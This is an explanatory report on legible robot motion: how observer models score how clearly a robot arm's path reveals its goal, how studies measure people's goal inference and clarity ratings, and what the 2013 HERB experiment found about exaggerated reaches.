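# Legible and Expressive Robot Motion: How Clear It Looks and How Well People Infer the Goal

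## What makes a robot's motion legible?

Roboticists call motion *legible* when it lets an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly, correctly and confidently. For example, when a robot arm and a person clear a table together, the arm may reach for one of two cups that stand close to each other. If the person can tell early which cup the arm is going for, they can take the other at the same time. Otherwise, they have to wait or guess.

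The same problem comes up when a delivery robot meets someone in a corridor, or when an assistive arm helps a person with a motor impairment pick something up. A robot could announce its goal in words or on a screen, but many robots have no voice, a screen takes the person's eyes off the task, and the person can already see the robot move.

Researchers check whether a motion was legible in two main ways. They can ask observers to name the goal while the robot is still moving, then record whether the answers are correct and how early they came. Or they can ask observers how clear the motion looked. The two measures don't always agree. Many robot planners use a third measure, a score computed from a mathematical model of an observer without input from people.

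### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that the two properties are different and often contradict each other. Roboticists had previously described legibility largely as a by-product of predictability, so that a robot's intentions would be clear if it moved the way people expected.

Their argument rests on two inferences that psychologists had already distinguished. Someone who sees a colleague pouring beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee, which is an inference from action to goal. Someone who already knows that the colleague wants coffee expects the grinder to come out, which is an inference from goal to action. Legible motion supports the first inference, so P(goal | path) is high. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, usually the most direct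 path, so P(path | goal) is high.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares legible motion to the handwriting people produce with some effort for a reader, and predictable motion to the handwriting they fall back on out of habit. Someone who opens a friend's diary expects the habitual handwriting.

Suppose the arm reaches straight for the right-hand cup of the two. An observer who knows the goal expects this path, so the motion is predictable. But for an observer who doesn't know the goal, the first half of the reach fits the other cup almost as well. To make the goal clear early, the arm has to move in a way that fits only the right-hand cup, such as swinging out to the right before it comes in. This is *exaggeration*, a deliberate departure from the expected path that makes the true goal stand out from the alternatives. Animators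 have used it for decades. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner produced it without being explicitly programmed to, when it searched for paths that made the true goal probable early on.

Whether predictability and legibility conflict depends on the scene. With a single cup on the table, a direct reach is both predictable and legible. With three cups in a row and the middle one as the goal, the direct reach is again the most legible option, since a swing to either side would suggest an outer cup. The closer together the possible goals are, the more the arm has to exaggerate. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) uses the scene to decide when a robot should exaggerate. It defines a scene as ambiguous if, somewhere along the efficient path, the true goal leads some other goal by less than a set margin of probability.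 In practice, the planner uses a geometric approximation that takes less compute, drawing an ellipse from the robot towards its goal and checking whether another object falls inside. The robot exaggerates its motion if one does and otherwise takes the efficient path.

### The observer model

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a numerical measure of how early and how strongly a path indicates its goal. Dragan and colleagues derived one from a formal model of the person watching.

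The model starts with a cost $C(\xi)$, which is low if the observer would regard the path $\xi$ as efficient and high if they would regard it as wasteful. Psychologists have found that people, including infants, expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently, and that this expectation extends to robots. $C$ describes what the observer expects the robot to minimize, regardless of what is easiest for the robot's motors. The simplest choice for $C$ is path length. Dragan and Srinivasa used half the sum of squared velocities in their planning examples, which also gives a straight reach the lowest cost.

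An observer who expects the cheapest path would hardly be astonished by one that is a centimetre longer. So the model gives every path some probability, and lets the probability fall exponentially as cost rises:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C(\xi))$$

Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7.

Next comes the part of the movement that the observer has already seen. Let $S$ be the start, $Q$ the robot's current position, and $\xi_{S \to Q}$ the stretch of path between them. For each candidate goal $G$, the model considers all the paths from $S$ to $G$ and works out what share of their total probability belongs to paths that begin with the observed stretch. Adding up infinitely many paths is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by its cheapest member. Bayes' rule then converts "how likely is this movement, given the goal" into "how likely is this goal, given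 the movement":

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp(-C(\xi_{S \to Q}) - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))} \cdot P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the minimum path cost from the current position to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the minimum path cost from the start to $G$. The prior $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought $G$ was before the robot moved, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals sum to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ via the movement seen so far with the minimum cost from the start, so $G$ becomes less probable if the robot has moved inefficiently with respect to it. The model observer infers the most probable goal.

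The last step condenses a whole movement into one number. Write $G^*$ for the true goal, $t$ for time, $\xi(t)$ for the robot's position at that time, and $T$ for the duration of the movement. The *model legibility score* is

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int (T-t)\,dt}$$

This is an average of the true goal's probability over the movement, with weight $T-t$, which is greatest at the start and shrinks to zero at the end. A path therefore scores well by making the goal probable early. Other weightings move the exaggeration earlier or later in the path.

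### A worked example

Put the start at (0, 0), the true goal at (1, 3) and the other goal at (−1, 3). Let cost be path length, and let the observer begin with no preference between the goals. Both goals are then equally far from the start, about 3.16 units, and the equal priors drop out too. So does $C(\xi_{S \to Q})$, because the distance already travelled is the same whichever goal the robot has in mind. What remains is a comparison of the distances still to go:

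$$P(G^*) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{true}}))}$$

A third of the way along the direct path, at (0.33, 1), the hand is 2.11 units from the true goal and 2.40 from the other. The difference of 0.29 gives the true goal a probability of about 0.57, hardly above the 0.50 the observer started with.

The table compares this with three detours. In each, the hand moves at constant speed in a straight line to a waypoint, then in another to the true goal.

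| Waypoint | Total path length | True goal's probability at the waypoint | Score for the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 1), on the direct path | 3.16 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1) | 3.41 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| (3, 1) | 5.99 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| (10, 1) | 19.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The first detour is worthwhile. It makes the path 8 per cent longer and raises the probability at the waypoint from 0.57 to 0.70, and a considerate person might make a bend of that size. The last detour gets the best score in the table, but it is absurdly long. The hand travels ten units sideways to fetch something three units away, on a path six times as long as it needs to be.

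The problem comes from the term that cancelled. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it has no effect on the model observer's inference, which depends only on where the hand is now and which goal it is nearer to. The list of goals also leaves out "neither of these" and "the robot has broken down", which a real person might well conclude on seeing the hand move past the edge of the table. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) make much the same diagnosis. They also prove that with their squared-velocity cost and two goals, a planner that keeps improving the score can become arbitrarily unpredictable, so they limit the path's cost.

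The 0.88 in the last row is almost the highest score possible in this scene. With path length as the cost, the two remaining distances can never differ by more than the gap between the goals, which is 2, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Even when the hand is resting on the true goal, the model observer assigns the other goal a 12 per cent chance. This limit depends partly on the units. If someone measured the same table in units half as long, every distance would double, and the 0.57 on the direct path would become 0.64 even though nothing on the table had moved. The score therefore does not predict how many people would guess right, unless someone has first fitted the scale to real people. It is safer to use the scores to rank paths within one scene. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, make the related point that a perfect score of 1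 is possible only when there is a single candidate goal and so nothing to infer.

### Three quantities that share a name

Papers use the word "legibility" for at least three things. The first is the model legibility score just described, which is calculated from a formula and a true goal, without human observers. The second is *measured goal inference*, the accuracy and timing of real observers' goal judgements, checked against the robot's true goal. The third is *rated clarity*, observers' ratings, usually on a numbered scale, of how clear or easy to read the motion was.

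Clarity ratings, goal inferences and model scores can disagree. A clarity rating doesn't depend on the robot's true goal, so an observer who is certain that the arm is reaching for the left-hand cup can give its motion the top rating while it reaches for the right-hand one. An observer can also identify the right goal early and still find the motion odd. The model score will be high for any path that fits the formula, including the one to (10, 1).

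*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has something close to all three. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers the person's target and helps reach it. The hidden goal is therefore the robot's guess about the target, and its motion has to reveal that guess. Liu and colleagues gave their planner a legibility term, which compares how well an action fits the guessed target with how well it fits the strongest alternative, and varied the term's weight. Twenty people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and participants said which target the robot had inferred. With a weight of zero, they were right in 54 of 100 trials, which is about chance. With weights of 5 and 10, they were right in 96 and 99.

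In separate trials, the same people rated how intuitive the robot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages, from the lowest weight to the highest, were 3.90, 6.70 and 8.35. Intuitiveness is similar to clarity but not identical. Ratings and inference accuracy both rose with the weight, but between the middle and highest weights accuracy had almost no room left to improve, while the average rating rose by 1.65 points. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that the highest weight made the robot much easier to read than the middle one did.

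Researchers often settle for ratings for practical reasons. When Liu and colleagues moved from the screen to a real arm, they dropped the halfway question because stopping the arm in mid-reach would have interrupted the interaction and raised safety risks. They kept the ratings and recorded how hard people pushed the joystick. The difference between ratings and measured inference can also be unclear in a study's hypotheses. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of a robot meeting people in a hallway, hypothesizes that people will infer the robot's intent faster and more accurately when it signals the side on which it will pass than when it signals its destination. It names survey responses as the evidence for that part of the hypothesis. Survey answers measure inference only if researchers check them against what the robot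 was actually going to do, and measuring how fast people infer the intent also requires timing them.

### The score in current use

The 2013 formula is still in use. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses it with path length as the cost and $T-t$ as the weight, as in the worked example. The paper is about how a robot can learn from people who interrupt and correct it. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm, and the legibility score is one of seven features that describe the arm's motion. "Goal inference" in that study means a computer's inference about what the person wanted, not the person's inference about the arm's goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (February 2026) uses the score in a similar way.

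Other researchers use it to plan paths, where assumptions about the observer affect the result. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, pointed out that legibility planners had tacitly assumed an observer who sees everything the robot does, whereas a person sees the motion from one place. Yammanuru and colleagues kept the 2013 score and observer model but restricted the observer's view to one region of the scene. The path that was most legible to an all-seeing observer went partly out of view, and its visible part scored 0.333, below the 0.440 of a straight line. A planner that took the region into account reached 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line. The runaway detours also appear in one of their figures, where the planned path grows more extreme between 80 and 1,000 rounds of optimization. All these results are computed, with no human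 observers.

The same goes for Legibility Modulator, which Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built to make legibility adjustable, as described in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. It uses diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step, here into a path and then into the robot's actions. Shi and colleagues restate the 2013 score but regard its goal probability as impractical to obtain directly. They instead put a bell curve around each goal, so a goal's probability depends on how near the robot is to it compared with the other goals. They scored a large set of curved training paths and ranked them from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). A user can then ask for a path at any point on that scale.

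The bell curves don't reduce the preference for detours, because the true goal's probability still rises towards 1 as the hand moves farther out on the side away from the rival goal. However, Shi and colleagues kept the training curves within bounds, which presumably keeps the generated paths reasonable.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on reaching for one of two blocks, in two dimensions and with a simulated arm in three. For one of the blocks in the three-dimensional version, Legibility Modulator scored 3.88 on a measure of how far the path stays from the wrong block. An earlier legibility planner scored 3.85, and a planner with no legibility component scored 3.05. Their other measure uses the same bell curves that ranked the training paths. By that measure, requesting lower legibility scores gave more ambiguous paths and requesting higher ones gave more legible paths. This is good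 evidence that the system produces paths that are legible by its own formula. They did not test whether people watching would name the block sooner, and they leave studies with human participants to future work.

Jacquet Crétides and colleagues have also not yet asked observers to judge the motion their switching planner produces. Averaged over 100 simulated runs in ambiguous block-reaching scenes, the planner raised the measure of distance from the wrong block from 0.52 to 0.70 compared with the underlying standard planner, but lowered efficiency from 0.67 to 0.43. When they ran it on a real arm, the arm also swung wide of the wrong block.

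## How do researchers test goal inference, and what do they ask people to rate?

To test whether a path that scores well by a formula also works for people who don't know where the robot is going, researchers have them commit to a goal before the robot arrives. Some researchers let observers stop the movement when they feel sure of the goal. Others stop it at a fixed point and ask for a guess, or have people work near the robot and measure when they act on what they have inferred. The same movement can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

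### Letting the observer stop the video

The observer watches a recording of the robot, presses a button as soon as they feel sure, and names the goal. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, note that researchers have mostly used this method with physical robots, which conveniently have an emergency stop, but have also used it with videos in online surveys.

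Observers choose when to answer, as they would have to in a real task, and one button press records both the answer and the time. But this method reveals little about the rest of the movement. If half the observers stop a 20-second video after 2 seconds and the other half stop it after 18, the average stopping time is 10 seconds, even though nobody stopped it then. Researchers learn nothing about the middle of the path except that the observers still watching didn't find it clear enough to answer.

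Stopping times also depend on how cautious people are. Two observers might both be 70 per cent sure of the goal after 6 seconds and 95 per cent sure after 14. If one answers at 70 per cent and the other waits for 95, their times differ by 8 seconds because of caution alone. Showing every motion to every person helps, because each person's caution then affects all the motions alike, but someone who has just watched one exaggerated reach may recognize the technique in the next.

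Pressing the button takes time too. A half-second delay is 2.5 per cent of a 20-second video but a quarter of a 2-second reach. Researchers sometimes slow their videos down for this reason, so people judge a robot that moves more slowly than a useful one would.

### Combining speed and accuracy

A stopped video yields two results per person, and it is tempting to merge them. The *time-and-accuracy score* gives zero for a wrong goal judgement and more points the earlier a right one comes. If the video lasts $T$ seconds and the observer stops it at $t$, then

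$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 - t/T & \text{if the named goal is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A score that combines speed and accuracy can favour a motion that more people misread. For example, if everyone stops a 20-second video of motion A at 12 seconds and names the right goal, each person scores 1 − 12/20 = 0.40. If everyone stops a 20-second video of motion B at 4 seconds and 60 per cent name the right goal, they score 0.80 each, the other 40 per cent score 0, and the mean is 0.48.

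Whether B should be judged better depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. An early guess that is right 60 per cent of the time may be worth having if the observer can simply switch to the other cup, but probably not if a wrong guess puts their hand in the way of the arm.

The score also rewards guessing. Observers who guess at random between two goals at the first frame are right half the time and earn a full point for each correct answer, so they average 0.50, which is higher than the score for either motion. One way to remove this reward is to make a wrong answer lose as many points as a right one would have gained at that moment.

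| Observers | Stop at | Right | Mean score | Mean score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching motion A | 12 s | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Watching motion B | 4 s | 60% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Tossing a coin | 0 s | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The size of the penalty is also a judgement. Even a penalty a quarter as large would lower B's score to 0.40, the same as A's. Readers can make that judgement themselves if a study reports the share of right answers and the stopping times separately, alongside any combined score.

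### Cutting the clip

Researchers can instead choose when people guess the goal. *Legibot* (2024) tested a planner for service robots that has to make clear which of two people the robot is approaching. The researchers recorded a simulated robot from each person's viewpoint and divided every recording into three parts, covering the first, second and third quarters of the path. For each part, viewers named the person they thought the robot was heading for. Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to a live task by pausing halfway through a trial, as described earlier.

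With a cut clip, all observers see the same amount of movement and have to answer, so caution matters much less. But a forced answer hides how ready the observer was to give it. Someone who is certain and someone who is guessing can choose the same answer, and the test doesn't measure when either of them would have reached for a cup.

The result can also depend on where researchers stop the motion. For one path that Wallkötter and colleagues tested, the share of correct answers dipped unexpectedly when viewers had seen half of it. Stopping only at the halfway point would have made that path seem less legible than stopping at a quarter.

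Cutting in several places avoids this, but it gives a planner several chances to beat the baseline. The *Legibot* researchers predicted that their planner would produce more correct answers than the baseline in at least one part of the path. If three parts are tested independently, each with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is about 14 per cent without a correction.

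Chance is easier to handle here than with stopped videos, because the number of options fixes it. If a share $q$ of observers know the goal and the rest guess evenly among $k$ options, the share of right answers will be

$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{k}$$

Rearranging gives $q = (kp-1)/(k-1)$. In Liu and colleagues' two-target trials without a legibility term, participants gave the right answer 54 per cent of the time, which corresponds to only 8 per cent real knowledge. With three targets, the same accuracy would correspond to 31 per cent. Accuracy figures from scenes with different numbers of goals are therefore comparable only after this correction.

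The formula assumes that people who don't know the goal guess evenly, but this assumption fails when a motion misleads them. If a robot swings left on its way to the right-hand cup, most observers will name the left-hand one, and accuracy will fall below chance. Accuracy of 10 per cent with two cups therefore means that the motion communicated the wrong goal quite effectively.

### Timing what people do

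Both kinds of test interrupt the task. To avoid this, researchers can use a *behavioural proxy*, an action that suggests a person has inferred the goal. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had people prepare tea orders with a robot arm and timed how long they took to say which cup it was going for or to start reaching for the matching ingredients. In a hallway, researchers can time how long a person and a robot take to get out of each other's way. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* measures how people walk, on the expectation that those who understand the robot will accelerate less and follow more regular paths.

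A proxy for goal inference measures the benefit that legible motion is supposed to bring, since an inference speeds up a shared task like making tea only if someone acts on it. But people's actions also depend on other things. They may know which cup the arm is reaching for and still hang back because they don't trust it, or they may step aside for any robot, wherever it is heading. Someone who walks smoothly past a robot in a hallway may have read its motion correctly or may never have looked up from their phone.

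Guessing and caution also affect proxies, but their effects are harder to see. Someone who starts early on a hunch looks like someone who understood early. In the tea study, one participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each round and responded very fast to the motion that everyone else found hardest to read. Researchers can detect or prevent some of this by recording false starts and varying the order of the goals.

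Some robots learn directly from such responses. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, thirty people worked on a joint task with a humanoid robot that started without any model of the observer. The robot developed legible behaviour when the researchers rewarded efficiency. Wallkötter and colleagues write the robot's score as a function of how long the person took to guess the goal, whether the guess was right, how long the movement lasted and how jerky it was, so the training signal is much the same as the measure of legibility.

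### What the rating items ask

Ratings are cheaper to collect than any of these, but the items differ a good deal in what they ask about.

A *confidence rating* records how sure an observer is of a particular judgement. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) collected these ratings from 31 nursing staff who worked with a patrolling robot in a healthcare centre. Staff chose one of five answers to each question, rated how sure they were from 1 to 7, and ticked how they knew, with guessing as one of the options. The questions were about how the robot worked, not where it was moving, but the format would suit a legibility study well. Each answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can check whether the people who felt sure were right.

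Clarity ratings are about the motion in general. The tea study used a four-item scale for this, but only two of the items measure the clarity of the motion. For those, participants rated whether the goal was easy to predict and whether the robot's way of moving made its intention clear. The other two items are about the robot's mind. Participants rated whether the robot could reason about how to help them predict its goal, and whether it was trying to do so. A direct reach towards the only cup on the table would be perfectly clear, but it would give people no reason to think the robot was trying to help.

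Other items measure predictability, or whether the motion matched what the observer expected. Predictability is hard to distinguish from legibility in everyday English, where a robot is "predictable" if you can tell where it is going. Dragan and colleagues had to rephrase their predictability items because the word was too easy to misunderstand in a task about predicting goals.

Finally, researchers ask for general impressions, such as how intuitive, competent, comfortable or safe the robot seemed. Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch, in *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety* (2012), showed people first-person videos in which a robot steered by one of two navigation algorithms crossed their path, and assessed how safe they felt. They regarded legibility as a precondition for feeling safe. A robot's speed and distance presumably matter too, so a safety rating is weak evidence about whether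 people could tell where the robot was going.

The table gives one example of each kind of item, and one of the items about the robot's intentions has its own row.

| What the item is about | Wording | Study | When it makes sense to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one judgement | "I am sure about this answer" | Gebellí and colleagues | Before the goal is known |
| Clarity of the motion | "It was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for" | Dragan and colleagues | Before or after |
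| The robot's intentions | "The robot was trying to move in a way that helped me" (shortened) | Dragan and colleagues | Before or after |
| Match with expectation | "The robot's reaching motion was surprising" (reverse-scored) | Dragan and colleagues | After |
| General impression | "I feel safe working next to the robot" | Dragan and colleagues | Before or after |

The last column matters most for clarity. An observer who rates a half-finished reach can only report how clear it seems so far. Once the arm has picked up a cup, the observer also knows whether their guess was right, which can change how clear the motion seems in retrospect. In the tea study, people filled in the scales after seeing which cups the arm took. A study that stops the video mid-reach to ask for a rating measures something different, even if the item has the same wording.

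The hallway study relies on survey questions about speed and accuracy, which have a related problem. People can't know whether they inferred the robot's intent accurately until the robot has shown it, and by then they have to remember when they worked it out.

### Single items and scales

A single item is quick to answer and its meaning is clear, but one odd phrase or careless answer directly affects the result. A scale of several items averages out some of that error. Researchers usually check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. The tea study's legibility scale reached 0.95, which is very high.

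However, a high alpha doesn't show that the items are about the same thing, only that the answers rise and fall together. People who found the arm easy to read may also have given it credit for trying, out of general goodwill. Averaging the items also hides any differences between them. Suppose one motion gets 7 on both clarity items and 5 on both items about the robot's mind, and another gets 5 on all four. The clarity items differ by 2 points, but the scale scores, 6 and 5, differ by only 1.

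Gebellí and colleagues asked for one overall rating of how well people understood the robot and separate ratings for each topic. They then correlated the two sets of ratings to check that the topic ratings measured what they were meant to.

The choice of rating item can change a study's conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' study, the highest legibility weight scored best on intuitiveness but not on ratings of the collaboration, which averaged 4.25 with no legibility term, 7.00 with the medium weight and 6.95 with the high one. Based on intuitiveness alone, the highest weight would be the best choice, but Liu and colleagues asked about both and concluded that a system should balance clarity against subtlety.

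They also recorded whether people felt, halfway through, that the robot had understood their intention. Without the legibility term, people felt this in 38 of 100 trials but correctly named the robot's inferred target in 54. With the medium and high weights, the two figures were identical. So when the motion is ambiguous, how often people feel understood can differ from how often they know what the robot has inferred.

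### Ten frameworks on the same paths

Because tests with people are expensive, many planners rely on a formula instead. Wallkötter and colleagues checked how well these formulas match people's guesses. They use the term "legibility framework" for a formula together with its usual planner.

Researchers describe a traditional approach in which they generate one path with a new planner and one with a baseline, ask people to guess the goal of each, and run a statistical test. If the new path does better, they conclude that the new planner is better. Comparing every pair of ten planners this way would take 45 tests. The approach also judges each planner by a single movement between two fixed points, although people use planners because they don't know those points in advance.

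Wallkötter and colleagues reversed the procedure by making a set of paths by hand, without using any of the frameworks, and having people guess the goals once. They then scored the same paths with every framework and checked whether each framework's ranking matched how well people had guessed the goals. Researchers can reuse the human data to test later frameworks.

The ten frameworks came from six papers on robot arms. They include the 2013 score from the previous section and Nikolaidis and colleagues' version of it, which takes the observer's viewpoint into account. To produce the paths, a real arm reached for one of three coloured objects in eight ways. Five reaches imitated movements from earlier research, two came from discussions with colleagues, and one was deliberately confusing. Wallkötter and colleagues cut each recording at 25, 50 and 75 per cent and also kept the full version,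 which gave 32 clips.

The researchers recruited 640 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw the four clips of one path, shortest first, and after each clip picked one of the three objects or "no answer". About 80 people judged each path.

Participants named goals and did not rate anything. Wallkötter and colleagues call the share of right answers "legibility", and sometimes "human ratings" or "perceived legibility". In this report's terms, it is measured goal inference. They read a share near 1 as legible and a share near 0 as illegible. But with three objects, random guesses are right a third of the time, so a share near 0 means that the motion misled people or that many of them declined to answer, and the share alone doesn't show which.

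#### Progress along the path

People generally inferred the goal better the more of a path they had seen. The deliberately confusing reach misled them at first, as intended. One of the two reaches that came out of discussions with colleagues also misled them at first, though nobody had meant it to. The other was particularly easy to read, so the researchers' intuitions were evidently not a reliable guide to how clear a reach would be.

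To compare the frameworks with people, Wallkötter and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations were around 0.5 in absolute value. The framework from *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* had the largest, but its score is computed using human guesses, so it was bound to agree with them. The best of the others overall was a formula that compares the direction of the robot's hand movement with the direction of the goal.

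All the frameworks that score a path by reward, as in reinforcement learning, had negative correlations. Wallkötter and colleagues attribute this to the rewards' penalty for long paths. The penalty is sensible when comparing two complete reaches, but here a 75 per cent clip is necessarily longer than a 25 per cent clip of the same reach, and it is also easier to read. The penalty therefore gave the worst scores to some of the clearest clips.

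Any score that improves as the hand gets closer to the goal will correlate to some extent with how well people do, even if it can't tell a clear reach from an unclear one, because people also do better later in the reach. Progress alone probably accounts for part of those correlations of around 0.5. Comparing the eight paths cut at the same point would remove this effect, but each correlation would then be based on only eight data points.

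Wallkötter and colleagues also ran each framework with the settings from its original paper, and they note that tuning might have improved performance. Their ranking therefore applies only to the formulas as published, on the reaching motions they tested.

#### Viewing angle

For a second experiment, the researchers used a simulated arm, partly because the pandemic kept them from using the real one. The arm reached towards one of four cubes in two different ways. Another 102 people watched the first half of both reaches from one of three camera angles and said which cube they thought the arm was reaching for.

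The share of right answers for the same reach changed with the viewing angle. Eight of the ten frameworks cannot reproduce this, because they give a reach the same score wherever the observer stands. The experiment had only two reaches, so these frameworks could at most identify which one was more legible. The 2013 score rated the straighter reach as more legible, but people answered correctly more often for the other one. The viewpoint version adjusted for the angle, but it builds on the 2013 score and did worse than the frameworks that ordered the reaches correctly. One framework gave both reaches the same score, so it had no correlation with people's answers.

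About 34 people saw the reaches from each angle. When about half the answers are right, a group that size has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the groups of 80 in the first experiment. The result is good evidence that researchers should deliberately fix or vary the viewpoint in a legibility test. It is much weaker evidence about which framework is best, because two reaches are very few for ranking formulas.

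### How often studies collect both kinds of measure

Papers that propose a planner tend to test goal inference, if they test anything on people. The framework papers that Wallkötter and colleagues examined commonly asked users to guess the goal. *Through the Clutter* (2024) surveys earlier planners for robot arms and finds more varied evaluations. One planner was tested with recorded videos of a scene with two objects, another worked in an abstract graphical environment and had no user study, and a third relied on a computed legibility score. *Through the Clutter* itself reports an in-person study with real robots in both cluttered and uncluttered scenes.

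Fewer studies seem to collect both kinds of measure. Gebellí and colleagues, citing a review of explainable AI, report that most studies in that field measure either how well people understand a system or how well they feel they understand it, but not both. Some treat the feeling as a substitute for actual understanding. The review covers AI systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about robot motion. The substitution would have failed in Gebellí and colleagues' own five-week study, because on topics where staff lacked information, their sense of understanding the robot grew as they spent more time around it, but their actual understanding did not.

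Other reviews are more useful for finding studies than for comparing their measures. Pascher, Gruenefeld and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, classify the literature by the kind of intent a robot communicates, the kind of robot and the human's role. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2020) review robots that explain themselves and note that researchers use words such as "transparency" and "legibility" in different ways, so sorting studies by the names of their measures is not safe.

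*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) collects both correct answers and ratings, in tests of robots that communicate through several channels, including speech. After each message, participants answered one question that had a correct answer and one that asked for a rating. The share of correct answers became the "legibility score" and the ratings became the "intuitiveness score". In the tea study, "legibility" was the name of a questionnaire scale, so its legibility results reflect participants' opinions and are not directly comparable with these test scores.

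Researchers who use both measures still have to find a way to compare them. In the 2026 study, the researchers transformed the average ratings to correct for skew, so a rise in the average from 4 to 5 changes the intuitiveness score about three times as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Gebellí and colleagues put correct answers and ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1, but they warn against comparing the values directly, because a rating of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7 come from different procedures. They instead compare trends and look for cases where one measure rises and the other does not.

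## Does moderate exaggeration help people infer the goal?

In the experiment that accompanied the 2013 model, moderate exaggeration helped people infer the goal slightly better. Later studies with more objects, other robot arms and other measures of success had less encouraging results. In one, an exaggerated reach did no better than a straight one, and in another it did clearly worse.

### The 2013 experiment

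Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested their model's prediction that, for the same reach, people can find one path more predictable and another more legible. The experiment used videos of a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human actor, each reaching for the right-hand one of two objects that stood close together. Each took a direct path in one video and swung out to the right in another. Dragan (2015) reports the experiment again in a doctoral thesis, with a follow-up.

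The researchers designed the paths by hand and used the model to check that they differed as intended. By the model's scores, exaggerating HERB's path raised its legibility slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, and lowered its predictability more, from 0.54 to 0.42. The predictability score is $\exp(-C)$, where $C$ is the path's cost, so the exaggerated path's cost was about 40 per cent higher.

To rule out other explanations, the researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same on both paths. They also cropped out the actor's head so that viewers couldn't follow the actor's gaze, and slowed the videos to roughly 20 seconds.

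The researchers recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk and split them into groups with different tasks. Those in the predictability groups knew the goal. They looked at the starting position, imagined the path the character would take and drew it. Then they watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched what they had imagined. Each of them rated both paths for one character.

People in the goal-inference groups didn't know the goal. They stopped the video as soon as they felt they knew it, then named it. Each person saw only one video because the goal was always the right-hand object. The published statistics imply about 247 usable answers, or roughly 41 for each of the six videos.

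The exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 on a score combining time and accuracy, and the direct paths averaged 5.73 (p = .019). The researchers calculate that random guesses at random moments would average 2.5, so the maximum must be 10. If everyone had named the right goal, a one-point gap would mean stopping a 20-second video about 2 seconds earlier. The actual gap could come from earlier answers, more correct ones, or both.

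The effect was small, with the choice of path accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The threshold of 2.5 is also low, since guessing immediately by coin toss would average 5, not far below the 5.73 for the direct paths.

The researchers were uneasy about scoring every wrong answer as zero, since someone who guesses wrong halfway through will still know the goal by the end. So they also estimated the probability of a correct inference at each moment. They assumed that everyone starts at 50 per cent and ends at 100, and joined those two points to each person's answer with straight lines. The estimated probability was higher for the exaggerated paths throughout. But each person answered only once, so a large part of each curve is assumed.

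### What people expected of HERB

The predictability ratings fitted the model less well. Across all three characters, people rated the direct path an average of 0.8 points closer to what they had imagined. This difference was clear for the dot (adjusted p < .001), but for HERB, people rated the exaggerated path at least as close to what they had imagined as the direct one.

The researchers count the human actor's result as support for the model, but the adjusted p-value they report is 0.28, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. It may be a misprint for 0.028. However, the same value appears in the thesis, so it is safest to treat the rating difference for the human actor as unproven.

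People's drawings help explain the result for HERB. They mostly drew a straight line for the dot and the human actor, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew something more like the exaggerated path.

The researchers then asked five people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and why, and got five different answers. One person expected HERB to come in from the right because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected the same motion, but because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third doubted that HERB was flexible enough to reach straight for the object and expected it to move one joint at a time, along two straight segments that met at a point on the right. The fourth imagined a grasp from above, and the fifth thought that HERB would push against the other object for support.

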